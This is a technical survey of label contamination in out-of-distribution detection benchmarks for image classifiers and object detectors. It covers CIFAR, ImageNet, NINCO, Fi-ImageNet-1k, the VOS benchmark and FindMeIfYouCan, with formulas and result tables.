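Contamination is the presence of ID classes among the images that a benchmark counts as OOD. For example, TinyImageNet contains golden retrievers and Persian cats, which belong to the dog and cat classes of CIFAR-10. If a benchmark for models trained on CIFAR-10 counts all of TinyImageNet as OOD, a detector that correctly accepts a golden retriever as a dog gets a lower score. Careful resizing does not fix this, because it does not change what the images show.

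### How known classes get in

Contamination usually begins when benchmark builders declare a whole dataset OOD because it is not the training dataset, or compare two lists of labels and keep the classes that don't match. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class of the OOD set is the same as an ID class or a kind of it, such as "hayfield" when "hay" is an ID class. In incidental contamination, the OOD label is correct but the picture also shows a known object, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

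Comparing labels can't reveal incidental contamination, and it misses categorical contamination when the two datasets name things at different levels of detail. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) lists tabby, borzoi and vizsla among its training classes but states that they have no semantic overlap with CIFAR-10, which has classes for cats and dogs. That paper studies generalization, so the mistake doesn't distort a detection score, but the same mistake in a detection benchmark would distort its scores.

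WordNet only partly helps dataset builders keep known classes out of the test images. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which arranges concepts in a tree, so builders can exclude everything above or below a known class. But "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, even though the pictures in that class mostly show German shepherds.

### CIFAR and its usual partners

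In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) re-sorted the images in CIFAR's usual OOD test sets by what they show. They first picked out whole classes that match a CIFAR class, such as three kinds of cat and six breeds of dog in TinyImageNet for CIFAR-10. They then searched the remaining classes for individual images that show a known object. The table gives the number of test images they reclassified as ID.

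| OOD dataset | Test images | Reclassified for CIFAR-10 | Reclassified for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12.1%) | 2,502 (25.0%) |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24.3%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 0 | 0 |
| The other CIFAR set | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Almost no LSUN images contain CIFAR-10 classes, but a quarter contain CIFAR-100 classes, presumably because LSUN includes bedrooms and CIFAR-100 has classes for beds, chairs, couches and tables. How contaminated a dataset is therefore depends on which classes are known.

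The zeros in the last row are based on the class lists, which Yang and colleagues describe as disjoint. A CIFAR-100 picture of a road would still count as OOD for CIFAR-10 even if it contained a car.

CIFAR-100's pickup trucks are similar to CIFAR-10's trucks, but they are not contamination under CIFAR-10's class definitions. Krizhevsky specifies that "truck" includes only big trucks, that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, and that neither includes pickups. *OODformer* (2021) also treats the two datasets as having no class in common, though it notes that trucks and pickup trucks share a concept. A user might still accept a pickup labelled as a truck, so an error on this class is weak evidence against a detector. Such errors also have little effect on the overall result, because only 100 of the 10,000 test images are pickups.

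Some researchers remove such neighbours anyway. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) drops five of CIFAR-100's twenty superclasses: both groups of vehicles, the small and medium-sized mammals, and the large carnivores. This removes lawn-mowers and rockets along with pickups. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) keeps only 50 classes, such as flowers, fruit and household items. Both choices reduce doubt about overlap, but they also remove foxes and bears, which a good detector should reject as unknown. Scores on these reduced sets are not comparable with scores on all of CIFAR-100.

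### What contamination does to a score

Suppose that a share c of the OOD set really shows ID classes, and that the detector scores those images just like other ID images. On the genuine OOD images, let its FPR95 be f and its AUROC be A. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so it also accepts 95% of the contaminating ones, and each of those counts as an error. A random ID image outscores a contaminating image only half of the time. Therefore

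measured FPR95 = (1 − c) f + 0.95 c

measured AUROC = (1 − c) A + 0.5 c

If 13% of the out-of-distribution test images show known classes (c = 0.13), this is close to TinyImageNet's share for CIFAR-10. A detector with an FPR95 of f = 0.20 and an AUROC of A = 0.95 on the other images then has a measured FPR95 of 0.174 + 0.124 ≈ 0.30 and a measured AUROC of 0.827 + 0.065 ≈ 0.89.

If a fraction c of the out-of-distribution test images contain known classes and score like in-distribution images, a detector's FPR95 rises from f by c(0.95 − f) and its AUROC falls from A by c(A − 0.5), so better detectors lose more. At c = 0.13, a perfect detector's FPR95 rises by 12 points, while that of a poor detector with f = 0.60 rises by less than 5. The difference between any two detectors is multiplied by 1 − c on both metrics.

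Under this assumption, contamination compresses the ranking but can't reverse it. A reversal requires detectors that differ in how well they recognise the contaminating objects. If g is the share of contaminating images that a detector accepts, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) f + c g

If c is again 0.13, a detector with f = 0.20 that recognises most of the known objects (g = 0.90) has a measured FPR95 of 29%. A detector with f = 0.25 that misses most of them (g = 0.30) is worse on both counts but has a better measured FPR95, at 26%.

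Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, an animal outside the known classes, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), a strong type of image classifier, recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the image. The benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

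### Why relabelling made CIFAR-10 scores worse

Yang and colleagues tested three published detectors on SCOOD, their re-sorted benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and TinyImageNet as the OOD dataset. The detectors' scores fell sharply, although by the arithmetic above, removing contamination should have improved them.

| Detector | FPR95, original | FPR95, SCOOD | AUROC, original | AUROC, SCOOD |
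|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 0.998 | 0.888 |
| Energy score | 1.56% | 50.6% | 0.995 | 0.904 |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 0.01% | 68.6% | 0.999 | 0.889 |

SCOOD moves the 1,207 known-class images in TinyImageNet to the ID side, where the detector has to accept them, instead of deleting them. ODIN had accepted only 46 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 images (0.46%), so it must have rejected at least 1,161 of those 1,207. The assumption that contaminating images score like ID data fails badly here, because ODIN was separating TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 regardless of what the images showed.

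A rough calculation shows how much of the collapse this explains. It assumes a detector that scores every CIFAR-10 image above every TinyImageNet image but can't tell TinyImageNet's known classes from its unknown ones. The ID set now has 11,207 images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. The detector accepts all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images first, so the other 647 must come from the 1,207 relabelled images, which is 54% of them. It will then accept about 54% of the unknown images too, close to the results for ODIN and the energy score.

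However, the same imaginary detector would have an AUROC of about 0.946, and all three real ones scored lower, so something besides the relabelling must have made the test harder. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) notes that SCOOD also removes resizing artifacts, which would have this effect. The drop therefore doesn't measure contamination alone.

Contamination can also do harm during training. Yang and colleagues applied outlier exposure to CIFAR-10, using TinyImageNet's training images as the outlier data. Because some of those images showed dogs and cats, the classifier learned to be uncertain about known classes, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. Their method, UDG, groups labelled and unlabelled images by feature. If labelled images of one class make up more than 80% of a group, UDG gives that label to the group's unlabelled images. Across SCOOD's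 six OOD sets, UDG lowered the average FPR95 from 50.5% with outlier exposure to 36.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the average FPR95 fell only from 80.1% to 75.5%.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such grouping still lets many wrongly sorted images into training, and they propose a different selection rule. They define SCOOD by its mixed training data as much as by its test sets. A SCOOD result may therefore come from a method that trained on TinyImageNet images, and comparing it with a post-hoc detector's result would be unfair.

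### Inspecting the OOD sets for ImageNet

Contamination is worse when ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset, because its 1,000 classes cover so much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each common OOD set and checked them for objects from those classes, including in the background. After excluding unclear images, they found ID objects in more than half of the images from three of the sets.

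Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues later tested a much stronger classifier, EVA02-L, on the full sets and on the images that remained after this inspection (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026). The table combines results from the two studies for eight of the sets. The last column is calculated from the contamination rate and the cleaned result, using the first FPR95 formula above.

| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Images with a known class | FPR95, cleaned sample | FPR95, full set | Full-set FPR95 from the formula |
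|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 9.2% | 25.3% | 60% |
| Species | 57.0% | 15.1% | 40.2% | 61% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | 7.3% | 30.0% | 54% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | 24.0% | 33.1% | 54% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 9.7% | 21.2% | 32% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 12.3% | 18.0% | 29% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3% |

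The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet has a class for mushrooms. The "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, which are also an ImageNet class. Other researchers had already removed four texture classes, such as "honeycombed", that match ImageNet classes, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed something from an ImageNet class.

Cleaning lowers the FPR95 in every row, as the formula predicts, but by much less than predicted. Solving the version with g for Places and Species suggests that EVA02-L accepted about 36% and 59% of the contaminating images, not 95%. Many of the known objects are probably small or partly hidden. These estimates are rough, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each result. Still, the simple formula looks more like a worst case than a usable correction for published scores.

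Bitterwolf and colleagues also used a ViT to compare two detectors on the same images before and after cleaning. On Species, cleaning lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance by 33.2 points and that of the maximum softmax probability by 25.6. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on all four sets they compared, so contamination had made its advantage look smaller than it was.

### NINCO

To replace the contaminated sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose candidate classes mostly from Species and checked each against dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. They excluded a class if any reasonable reading of an ImageNet label covered it. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one of ImageNet's names for its class is just "orangutan", although another refers only to the Bornean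 species. They allowed the northern elephant seal because ImageNet's "sea lion" label doesn't cover it.

They then looked at every image themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 classes. They removed any image with a visible or possible ID object, and any without the OOD object itself, such as a photograph of animal tracks. The predictions may have made them more likely to notice objects that a ViT recognises than objects it misses.

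Rankings changed on NINCO. For one pretrained ViT, ViM, which combines features with logits, was the best method on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. With the softmax score, ViTs pretrained with CLIP led on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, beat them on NINCO. NINCO's images are different as well as less contaminated, so these results don't show how much of the change came from removing contamination.

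Clean labels also make individual failures informative. The ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination overall, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the donuts as in-distribution. Classifiers often confuse these fur seals with sea lions and donuts with bagels.

NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any detector should reject, such as plain black or white ones. The Mahalanobis distance failed several of these tests on most networks. With a ConvNeXt, it accepted every plain black image, the kind of image a broken camera might produce.

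### Unknown classes among ImageNet's own images

A hand-checked OOD set can still come from a different source than the ID images, which allows the shortcuts described in the previous section. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by taking OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, where some mislabelled images show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Their dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 such images covering 522 different classes.

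The candidate images came from ReImageNet, a project that re-examined all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. For each of these, annotators saw a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label. Two annotators judged each image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and all three had to agree. An image counted as OOD only if it contained no known object and showed something the annotators could name specifically.

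They accepted 655 images as OOD, found a known class in 962 and set aside 980 as ambiguous. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of the candidates as showing none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but 197 of those turned out to show one.

The new set is very hard. With EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, the results were:

| OOD set | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
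| ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set built to isolate semantic shift | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The small size of the set doesn't explain the gap, because with 655 images the 95% margin of error is less than 4 points. That margin is still too wide to rank the top few detectors, which are often within 3 points of each other.

According to the paper's abstract, no combination of classifier and detector achieves an FPR95 below 51%, while the best result in its table of supervised classifiers is 64.4%. Both figures are correct because they come from different kinds of models. The 64.4% belongs to DINOv3-7B, a large pretrained network with a classification layer trained on ImageNet. The 51% belongs to SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model not trained on ImageNet's labels. Its score uses "negative" names, like that of the CLIP-based detector tested on CIFAR.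 With about 20 lookalikes for each known class, supplied by GPT-5.4, as negatives, the FPR95 was 51.3%. Adding words from WordNet lowered it to 51.2%.

With the 522 correct names as negatives, the same model reached 6.0%. No real detector could have that list, but the result shows that the model's features can separate most of these images given the right names. The 51% may look slightly better than it should, because GPT-5.4 also wrote descriptions that the annotators consulted when naming the images.

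### Whether old labelling mistakes represent novelty

Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k shows something outside the known classes that ImageNet's label checkers accepted as a known class. More than half (358) show something closely related to the labelled class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others show something less closely related, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. Animals make up 58% of the set.

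These images are a good sample of the unknowns that people are likely to mistake for one of ImageNet's classes, but not of everything a deployed classifier might receive. People are unlikely to mistake a selfie or a blank frame for one of those classes, so such images would probably have been left out. Requiring a specific name also excludes objects that nobody could identify, which are arguably the most novel.

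Close relatives account for only part of the difficulty. Averaged over eight vision-language models, a simple score that uses only the known class names had an FPR95 of 83.1% on the close relatives, 75.6% on the other images and 60.9% on NINCO.

Another possible reason is that ImageNet's training images were collected the same way and probably contain similar mistakes. One of the 655 images shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". If the training set also contains barbs with that label, a classifier trained on it has learned to label barbs as electric rays, so its detector accepts them. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not search the training images for these mistakes, so nobody knows how much of the 65% comes from learned mislabelling and how much from failure to detect new classes.

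## COCO and the testing of object detectors

The tests described so far give each image a single OOD score. Most COCO images show several kinds of object, and a model may have been trained on only some of them, so tests of object detectors score each bounding box instead.

A typical detector proposes about a thousand boxes per image, each with a confidence for every known class. It discards boxes below a confidence threshold, removes duplicates and outputs the rest. Only the output boxes get an OOD score. Training rewards the detector for boxing known objects and treating everything else as background, so it may box an unknown object, such as a camel, and label it a horse, or it may draw no box at all.

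### COCO as a source of known and unknown objects

COCO also provides ID data for multi-label classifiers, which predict all the known classes in an image without locating them. The softmax suits this task poorly because its probabilities must sum to 1. If "dog" and "chair" both have a logit of 10 and the other 78 classes have 0, the top probability is only 0.50, although the classifier has recognised both objects. Multi-label classifiers instead convert each logit z_k into a separate probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)), and an OOD score can add up the evidence from several classes. The ID or OOD decision still applies to the whole image, so a picture of a dog beside an unknown machine counts as ID.

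*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) noted that detectors often label unknown objects as known ones with very high confidence, and proposed the first protocol for open-set object detection. Researchers usually train on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, and test on COCO, which labels the same 20 classes and 60 others. VOC has a class for horses but none for zebras, and *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han and colleagues, 2022) shows a VOC-trained detector confidently labelling a zebra as a horse.

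Early metrics count the unknown objects that a detector labels as known. The absolute open-set error is the number of these mistakes, and the wilderness impact relates them to the number of known detections. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) argues that both metrics measure how well a detector handles known objects. A detector that ignored every unknown object would have a perfect score on both.

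The same paper questions whether finding every unknown object is a well-defined task, since it is unclear what counts as an object. A car's tyre, for example, might count as an object separate from the car. This problem doesn't arise in image classification, where the classifier only has to give one answer per image.

*Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) points out that neither VOC nor COCO labels unknown objects thoroughly, so a correct box around an unlabelled lamp counts as a mistake. To deal with this, the paper introduces two test sets, COCO-OOD with only unknown objects and COCO-Mix with both known and unknown ones.

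### The VOS benchmark

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, found a way to test detectors without labelling any unknown objects. Their benchmark has since become the standard one for OOD scores on boxes:

1. Train an object detector on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC or the 10 classes of BDD100K.
2. Choose a confidence threshold using ID images.
3. Run the detector on ID test images and count every box above the threshold as ID.
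4. Run it on photographs from COCO and OpenImages, a large collection with hundreds of labelled classes, that contain no known object. Count every box above the threshold as OOD.
5. Give every box an OOD score and compute the AUROC and FPR95 over all the boxes.

The fourth step makes labels unnecessary because any known class that the detector assigns in an image with no known objects must be wrong, wherever the box is. This works only if the images contain no known objects, and Du and colleagues state that they checked the OOD images by hand. According to Kumar and colleagues (2023), the OOD sets for VOC contain 930 images from COCO and 1,761 from OpenImages.

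Because the metrics are computed over boxes, an image with five boxes counts five times and an image with none does not count. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, report how many boxes a standard detector produces:

| ID dataset | Boxes on ID images | Boxes on COCO images | Boxes on OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 17,155 | 1,216 | 2,171 |
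| BDD100K | 206,339 | 2,382 | 1,312 |

The FPR95 threshold rejects 5% of the ID boxes. For BDD100K, that is about 10,300 boxes on 10,000 images, or roughly one false alarm per image. These false alarms far outnumber all the OOD boxes for BDD100K.

VOS, the method that Du and colleagues tested on this benchmark, trains the detector with invented unknown objects. For each known class c, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of the training objects, with mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. It draws random points from these distributions and keeps only the very improbable ones, which lie at the edges of the classes. These points exist only as features, so the method doesn't have to generate any pictures. A small additional network learns to separate them from real training objects, using a weighted version of the energy score:

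s(x, b) = log(w_1 exp(z_1) + … + w_K exp(z_K))

Here z_1, …, z_K are the logits for box b in image x. The detector learns the weights w_k during training, which helps when some classes are much more common than others. At test time, the additional network turns this score into a probability that the box is ID.

Du and colleagues reported these results with COCO as the OOD dataset:

| Method | VOC, FPR95 | VOC, AUROC | BDD100K, FPR95 | BDD100K, AUROC |
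|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 71.0% | 0.835 | 80.9% | 0.759 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5% | 0.593 | 57.7% | 0.849 |
| Energy score | 56.9% | 0.837 | 60.1% | 0.775 |
| CSI | 59.9% | 0.818 | 47.1% | 0.841 |
| VOS | 47.5% | 0.887 | 44.3% | 0.869 |

VOS had the lowest FPR95 on both datasets and left the detector's accuracy on known objects almost unchanged, but it still accepted nearly half of the wrong boxes. The Mahalanobis distance was almost useless with VOC as ID but one of the better scores with BDD100K, so the ranking of methods on one ID dataset is a poor guide to their ranking on the other.

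### Newer scores and the size of a box

Lee and colleagues reran several methods on the same benchmark in 2026 and added their own, PLUM. The 2023 method SAFE trains a small network on the features of an unchanged detector. Each cell gives the FPR95, then the AUROC.

| Method | VOC against COCO | VOC against OpenImages | BDD100K against COCO | BDD100K against OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 60.3%, 0.847 | 60.8%, 0.820 | 42.5%, 0.901 | 39.4%, 0.908 |
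| VOS | 46.4%, 0.896 | 54.4%, 0.857 | 45.9%, 0.865 | 37.0%, 0.887 |
| SAFE | 51.1%, 0.786 | 24.0%, 0.907 | 23.9%, 0.920 | 14.0%, 0.953 |
| PLUM | 44.2%, 0.915 | 29.3%, 0.945 | 24.4%, 0.951 | 13.9%, 0.975 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, and unlike VOS it needs no retraining. On VOC against COCO, however, its FPR95 is only about two points lower than VOS's.

Most of PLUM's gain comes from comparing boxes of similar size. Lee and colleagues explain why this matters with a simple example. Suppose that the distance from the training data averages 10 for small known objects and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that unknown objects of either size lie 2 units farther out. Small and large boxes are equally common. When two boxes have the same size, the unknown object is farther out than the known one 92% of the time. A small unknown object is practically always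 farther out than a large known one, but a large unknown object is practically never farther out than a small known one. The AUROC over all four combinations is therefore

(0.92 + 0.92 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

PLUM first computes a Mahalanobis distance from features inside the box, taken from the last layer before those built specifically for the known classes. It then compares the resulting score S(b) only with the scores of n known boxes of similar size. If the box touches the edge of the image, so do the boxes in the comparison. The final score is its rank among them:

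u(b) = (1 + number of comparison boxes scoring at most S(b)) / (n + 1)

In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The giraffe's rank was 0.002, while a real horse had a rank of 0.92.

With VOC as ID, comparing boxes within size groups raised the average AUROC of the same distance score from 0.742 to 0.918, and the full method reached 0.930. Grouping also spread the false alarms more evenly. On BDD100K, a single threshold meant to reject 5% of known objects rejected 36.6% of them in the worst-affected group, compared with 5.8% for PLUM. A single FPR95 figure does not show this unevenness, which was worst for small boxes and boxes at the edge of the image.

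Lee and colleagues also checked whether their score depends on the object or on the rest of the photograph. They placed boxes of the same size where the detector had found nothing and compared these background boxes between ID and OOD images. If the score doesn't depend on which dataset a photograph came from, its AUROC on these boxes should be 0.5. PLUM stayed within 0.06 of that on three of the four pairs but reached 0.735 on VOC against OpenImages, which suggests that part of its high AUROC on that pair comes from differences between the datasets. The check isn't perfect, because a background box may still contain an unknown object that the detector missed.

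A different approach is to erase the detected object and use an image generator to fill the space with an object of the predicted class. If the detector has labelled a zebra as a horse, the generator produces a horse, and the difference from the original image reveals the mistake. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* reports that this method outperforms earlier ones. However, the method uses knowledge from the generator's training data that the detector doesn't have.

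### Known objects in the OOD images

The hand check by Du and colleagues missed many known objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, searched the OpenImages test set with a detector trained on more than 500 classes. They found 220 known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images (5.6%). Those 220 objects equal 12.8% of the objects the VOC model detected and 13.8% of those the BDD100K model detected. The share of detections is higher than the share of images because a detector is most likely to box the things it was trained to find.

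Suppose an image in the OOD set contains three cars and the detector finds 90% of cars. On average it draws 2.7 correct boxes, and a good OOD score accepts nearly all of them. The benchmark counts each accepted box as an error, so the measured FPR95 rises and the AUROC falls. This effect grows as the detector gets better at finding cars.

When Wu and colleagues removed the faulty images, the FPR95 fell by 9.9 points with VOC as ID and by 5.6 points with BDD100K. The larger drop is surprising because, by the contamination formula in the previous section, a 13% share of known objects should raise a true FPR95 of 50% by only about 6 points. Removing a whole image also removes its other boxes, which may explain some of the extra drop.

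In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) separately inspected the OOD images for VOC by hand and found similar mistakes. People or parts of people appeared in 106 images, and dining tables in 142. "Dining table" is a VOC class, so a detector that boxes one of these tables is correct. Tables are easy to miss in a search by label because annotators often labelled the pizza, forks and glasses but not the table under them.

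### Unknown objects in the ID images

The opposite mistake, counting unknown objects as ID, affects the threshold. The benchmark counts every box on an ID image as ID, but some VOC and BDD100K images contain unlabelled objects from unknown classes, such as the penguins and camels in examples shown by Wu and colleagues.

Suppose that the ID images produce 100 boxes, of which 96 surround known objects and 4 surround camels that the detector has labelled as horses. The FPR95 threshold must accept 95 of the 100. A good OOD score ranks the four camels last, so they account for four of the five boxes the threshold can reject, leaving only one known object that it can reject. With correct labels, the camels would not count towards the limit, and the threshold could reject four of the 96 known objects. The mislabelled camels therefore lower the threshold, which lets more wrong boxes through on the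 OOD images and raises the FPR95. They also lower the AUROC, because the benchmark counts their low scores as mistakes.

Wu and colleagues estimated the number of such objects with a pretrained detector:

| ID test set | Images with an unknown object | Unknown objects | Known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 1,652 of 10,000 (16.5%) | 8,129 | 185,945 |
| PASCAL VOC | 430 of 4,952 (8.7%) | 746 | 12,648 |

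Unknown objects make up about 4% of all objects in BDD100K and 6% in VOC. If a detector drew boxes around all of them and its OOD score ranked them last, they would use up most or all of the 5% allowance. Detectors miss many of them, so the effect is smaller. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect directly.

Wu and colleagues also blame unusual known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, for lowering the threshold. Removing these from the VOC test set reduced the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 53.8% to 44.7%. But these objects still belong to known classes, and a detector in use will encounter them. Wu and colleagues also used a distance-based method to decide which objects were unusual, so a distance-based score was bound to benefit from their removal. They recommend reporting results with and without the unusual objects. The results that include them are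 closer to real use.

OOD detection remains difficult even with cleaner test images. Wu and colleagues built two new sets of 1,000 OpenImages photographs each, using an automatic detector to exclude images with known classes. They retrained their YOLO detectors, a fast type of object detector, to draw fewer boxes on unknown objects, then applied seven OOD scores to the remaining boxes. For VOC, the best FPR95 was 49% on the near-OOD set and 60% on the far-OOD set. For BDD100K, the corresponding figures were 70% and 67%. The boxes that remain after this retraining are probably the hardest ones, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier tables.

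The paper's BDD100K figures for two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, are identical to four decimal places for all seven scores. The detectors have very different designs, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

### Images without a single box

Correcting the labels does not help with objects that the detector ignores. Montoya and colleagues counted the images in the VOS benchmark on which the detector drew no box above its confidence threshold:

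| Detector | VOC, COCO images | VOC, OpenImages images | BDD100K, COCO images | BDD100K, OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.8% | 27.4% | 45.3% | 59.2% |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | 32.6% | 24.1% | 40.4% | 53.7% |

With BDD100K as ID and OpenImages as OOD, the published AUROC and FPR95 of a standard detector describe only about 41% of the OOD images, because the other images contain no boxes and have no effect on either metric.

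Even when a detector draws a box in an image, the box may reveal nothing about the unknown object. In one of Montoya and colleagues' examples, the detector misses the camels and draws a mistaken "car" box elsewhere in the image. If the OOD score rejects this box, the benchmark counts a success, although the system has not detected the camels. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score identifies wrong boxes, which is useful, but readers can easily mistake this for the ability to find unknown objects.

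### Counting found, mistaken and ignored objects

FindMeIfYouCan, the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues built in response, uses the labels of the unknown objects. They removed the overlapping images, first by label and then by looking at each remaining image. For VOC, they divided the images into near and far sets by whether the objects resembled a known class. Zebras are near because they resemble horses, and laptops because they resemble televisions. They also added new images to these sets.

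For BDD100K, Montoya and colleagues removed only images that showed people. They call the remaining images "farther" because, as measured with CLIP, these were less similar to BDD100K than the "far" images were to VOC.

| ID dataset | OOD set | COCO images | OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Near | 1,174 | 908 |
| PASCAL VOC | Far | 938 | 1,179 |
| BDD100K | Farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

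The benchmark counts a box as a match for a labelled object if their overlap is large enough. The overlap is the area that the box and the label share, divided by the total area that they cover together, and it must be at least 0.5. Each labelled unknown object then has one of three outcomes:

- T objects have a matching box that the OOD score rejects, so the system has recognised them as unknown.
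- M objects have a matching box that the score accepts, so the system has mistaken them for a known class.
- D objects have no matching box, so the detector has ignored them.

Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the system recognises as unknown:

R_U = T / (T + M + D)

The normalised open-set error is the share that it mistakes for known ones:

nOSE = M / (T + M + D)

Dividing by the number of labelled unknown objects makes the old absolute count comparable between datasets. Unknown precision is the share of rejected boxes that match a labelled unknown object. With F rejected boxes that match nothing, it is

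P_U = T / (T + F)

Suppose that the test photographs contain ten labelled unknown objects. The detector boxes four of them and misses the other six. The OOD score rejects three of the four boxes and accepts one, and it also rejects two boxes on empty background. Unknown recall is 3/10, the normalised open-set error is 1/10, and unknown precision is 3/5. If the photographs had not contained the six missed objects, the AUROC would be the same, but unknown recall would be 3/4.

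A low normalised open-set error has to be read together with unknown recall, because a detector that detects nothing has an error of zero.

On the cleaned sets, with VOC as ID, VOS had a lower FPR95 than the energy score of an ordinary Faster R-CNN on the far images from COCO (44.9% against 56.2%), but only a slightly lower one on the near images (44.6% against 45.5%). On the near images from OpenImages, its FPR95 was higher (60.0% against 57.9%). Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi that the advantage of VOS largely disappears when the known and unknown objects both come from COCO. Part of its advantage on the original benchmark may therefore depend on the difference between the datasets.

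### Why detectors find near unknowns more often

The systems that Montoya and colleagues tested missed most unknown objects in every set. Averaged over detectors, they recognised about 14% of near unknown objects. For farther objects, the average was about 3% with scores based on the detector's outputs and about 9% with scores based on its internal features.

The next table shows results for an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the energy score. The share of ignored objects is 100% minus the sum of unknown recall and the normalised open-set error.

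| OOD set | Unknown recall | Normalised open-set error | Ignored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% | 0.865 |
| COCO, far | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% | 0.823 |
| COCO, farther | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% | 0.724 |
| OpenImages, near | 15.2% | 18.1% | 66.7% | 0.815 |
| OpenImages, far | 6.6% | 5.8% | 87.6% | 0.818 |
| OpenImages, farther | 3.4% | 0.6% | 96.0% | 0.733 |

On OpenImages, the AUROC is practically the same for near and far objects, while unknown recall falls by more than half.

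In image classification, near-OOD images are usually the harder ones. A classifier scores every image, so the only question is whether the score can tell a wolf from a dog. A detector also has to notice the object, so unknown recall is a product of two probabilities:

R_U = P(box) × P(rejection given a box)

A zebra looks enough like a horse for a detector trained on horses to draw a box around it, and the OOD score may then lead to its rejection. A detector trained on traffic will probably treat a spoon as background, so the spoon gets no OOD score, however easy it would be to recognise as unknown.

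In the COCO rows, the detector boxed 41% of near objects, 20% of far ones and 5% of farther ones. The energy score rejected 61%, 50% and 60% of those boxed objects, with no clear trend. Nearly all of the fall in unknown recall therefore occurred because the detector boxed fewer objects.

This also qualifies the finding that detectors mistake near objects for known ones more often. The normalised open-set error falls from 16.0% to 2.0% across the COCO sets, mostly because the detectors draw boxes around fewer of the distant objects. Among boxed objects, the share mistaken for a known class was 39% for near, 50% for far and 40% for farther objects. On OpenImages, the shares were 54%, 47% and 15%, so resemblance to known classes does seem to cause some of the confusion there.

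The farther sets have a different ID dataset as well as less similar objects, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. BDD100K has fewer classes than VOC, and the detectors are less accurate on it, so some of the missing boxes may be due to the detector rather than the distance of the unknown objects.

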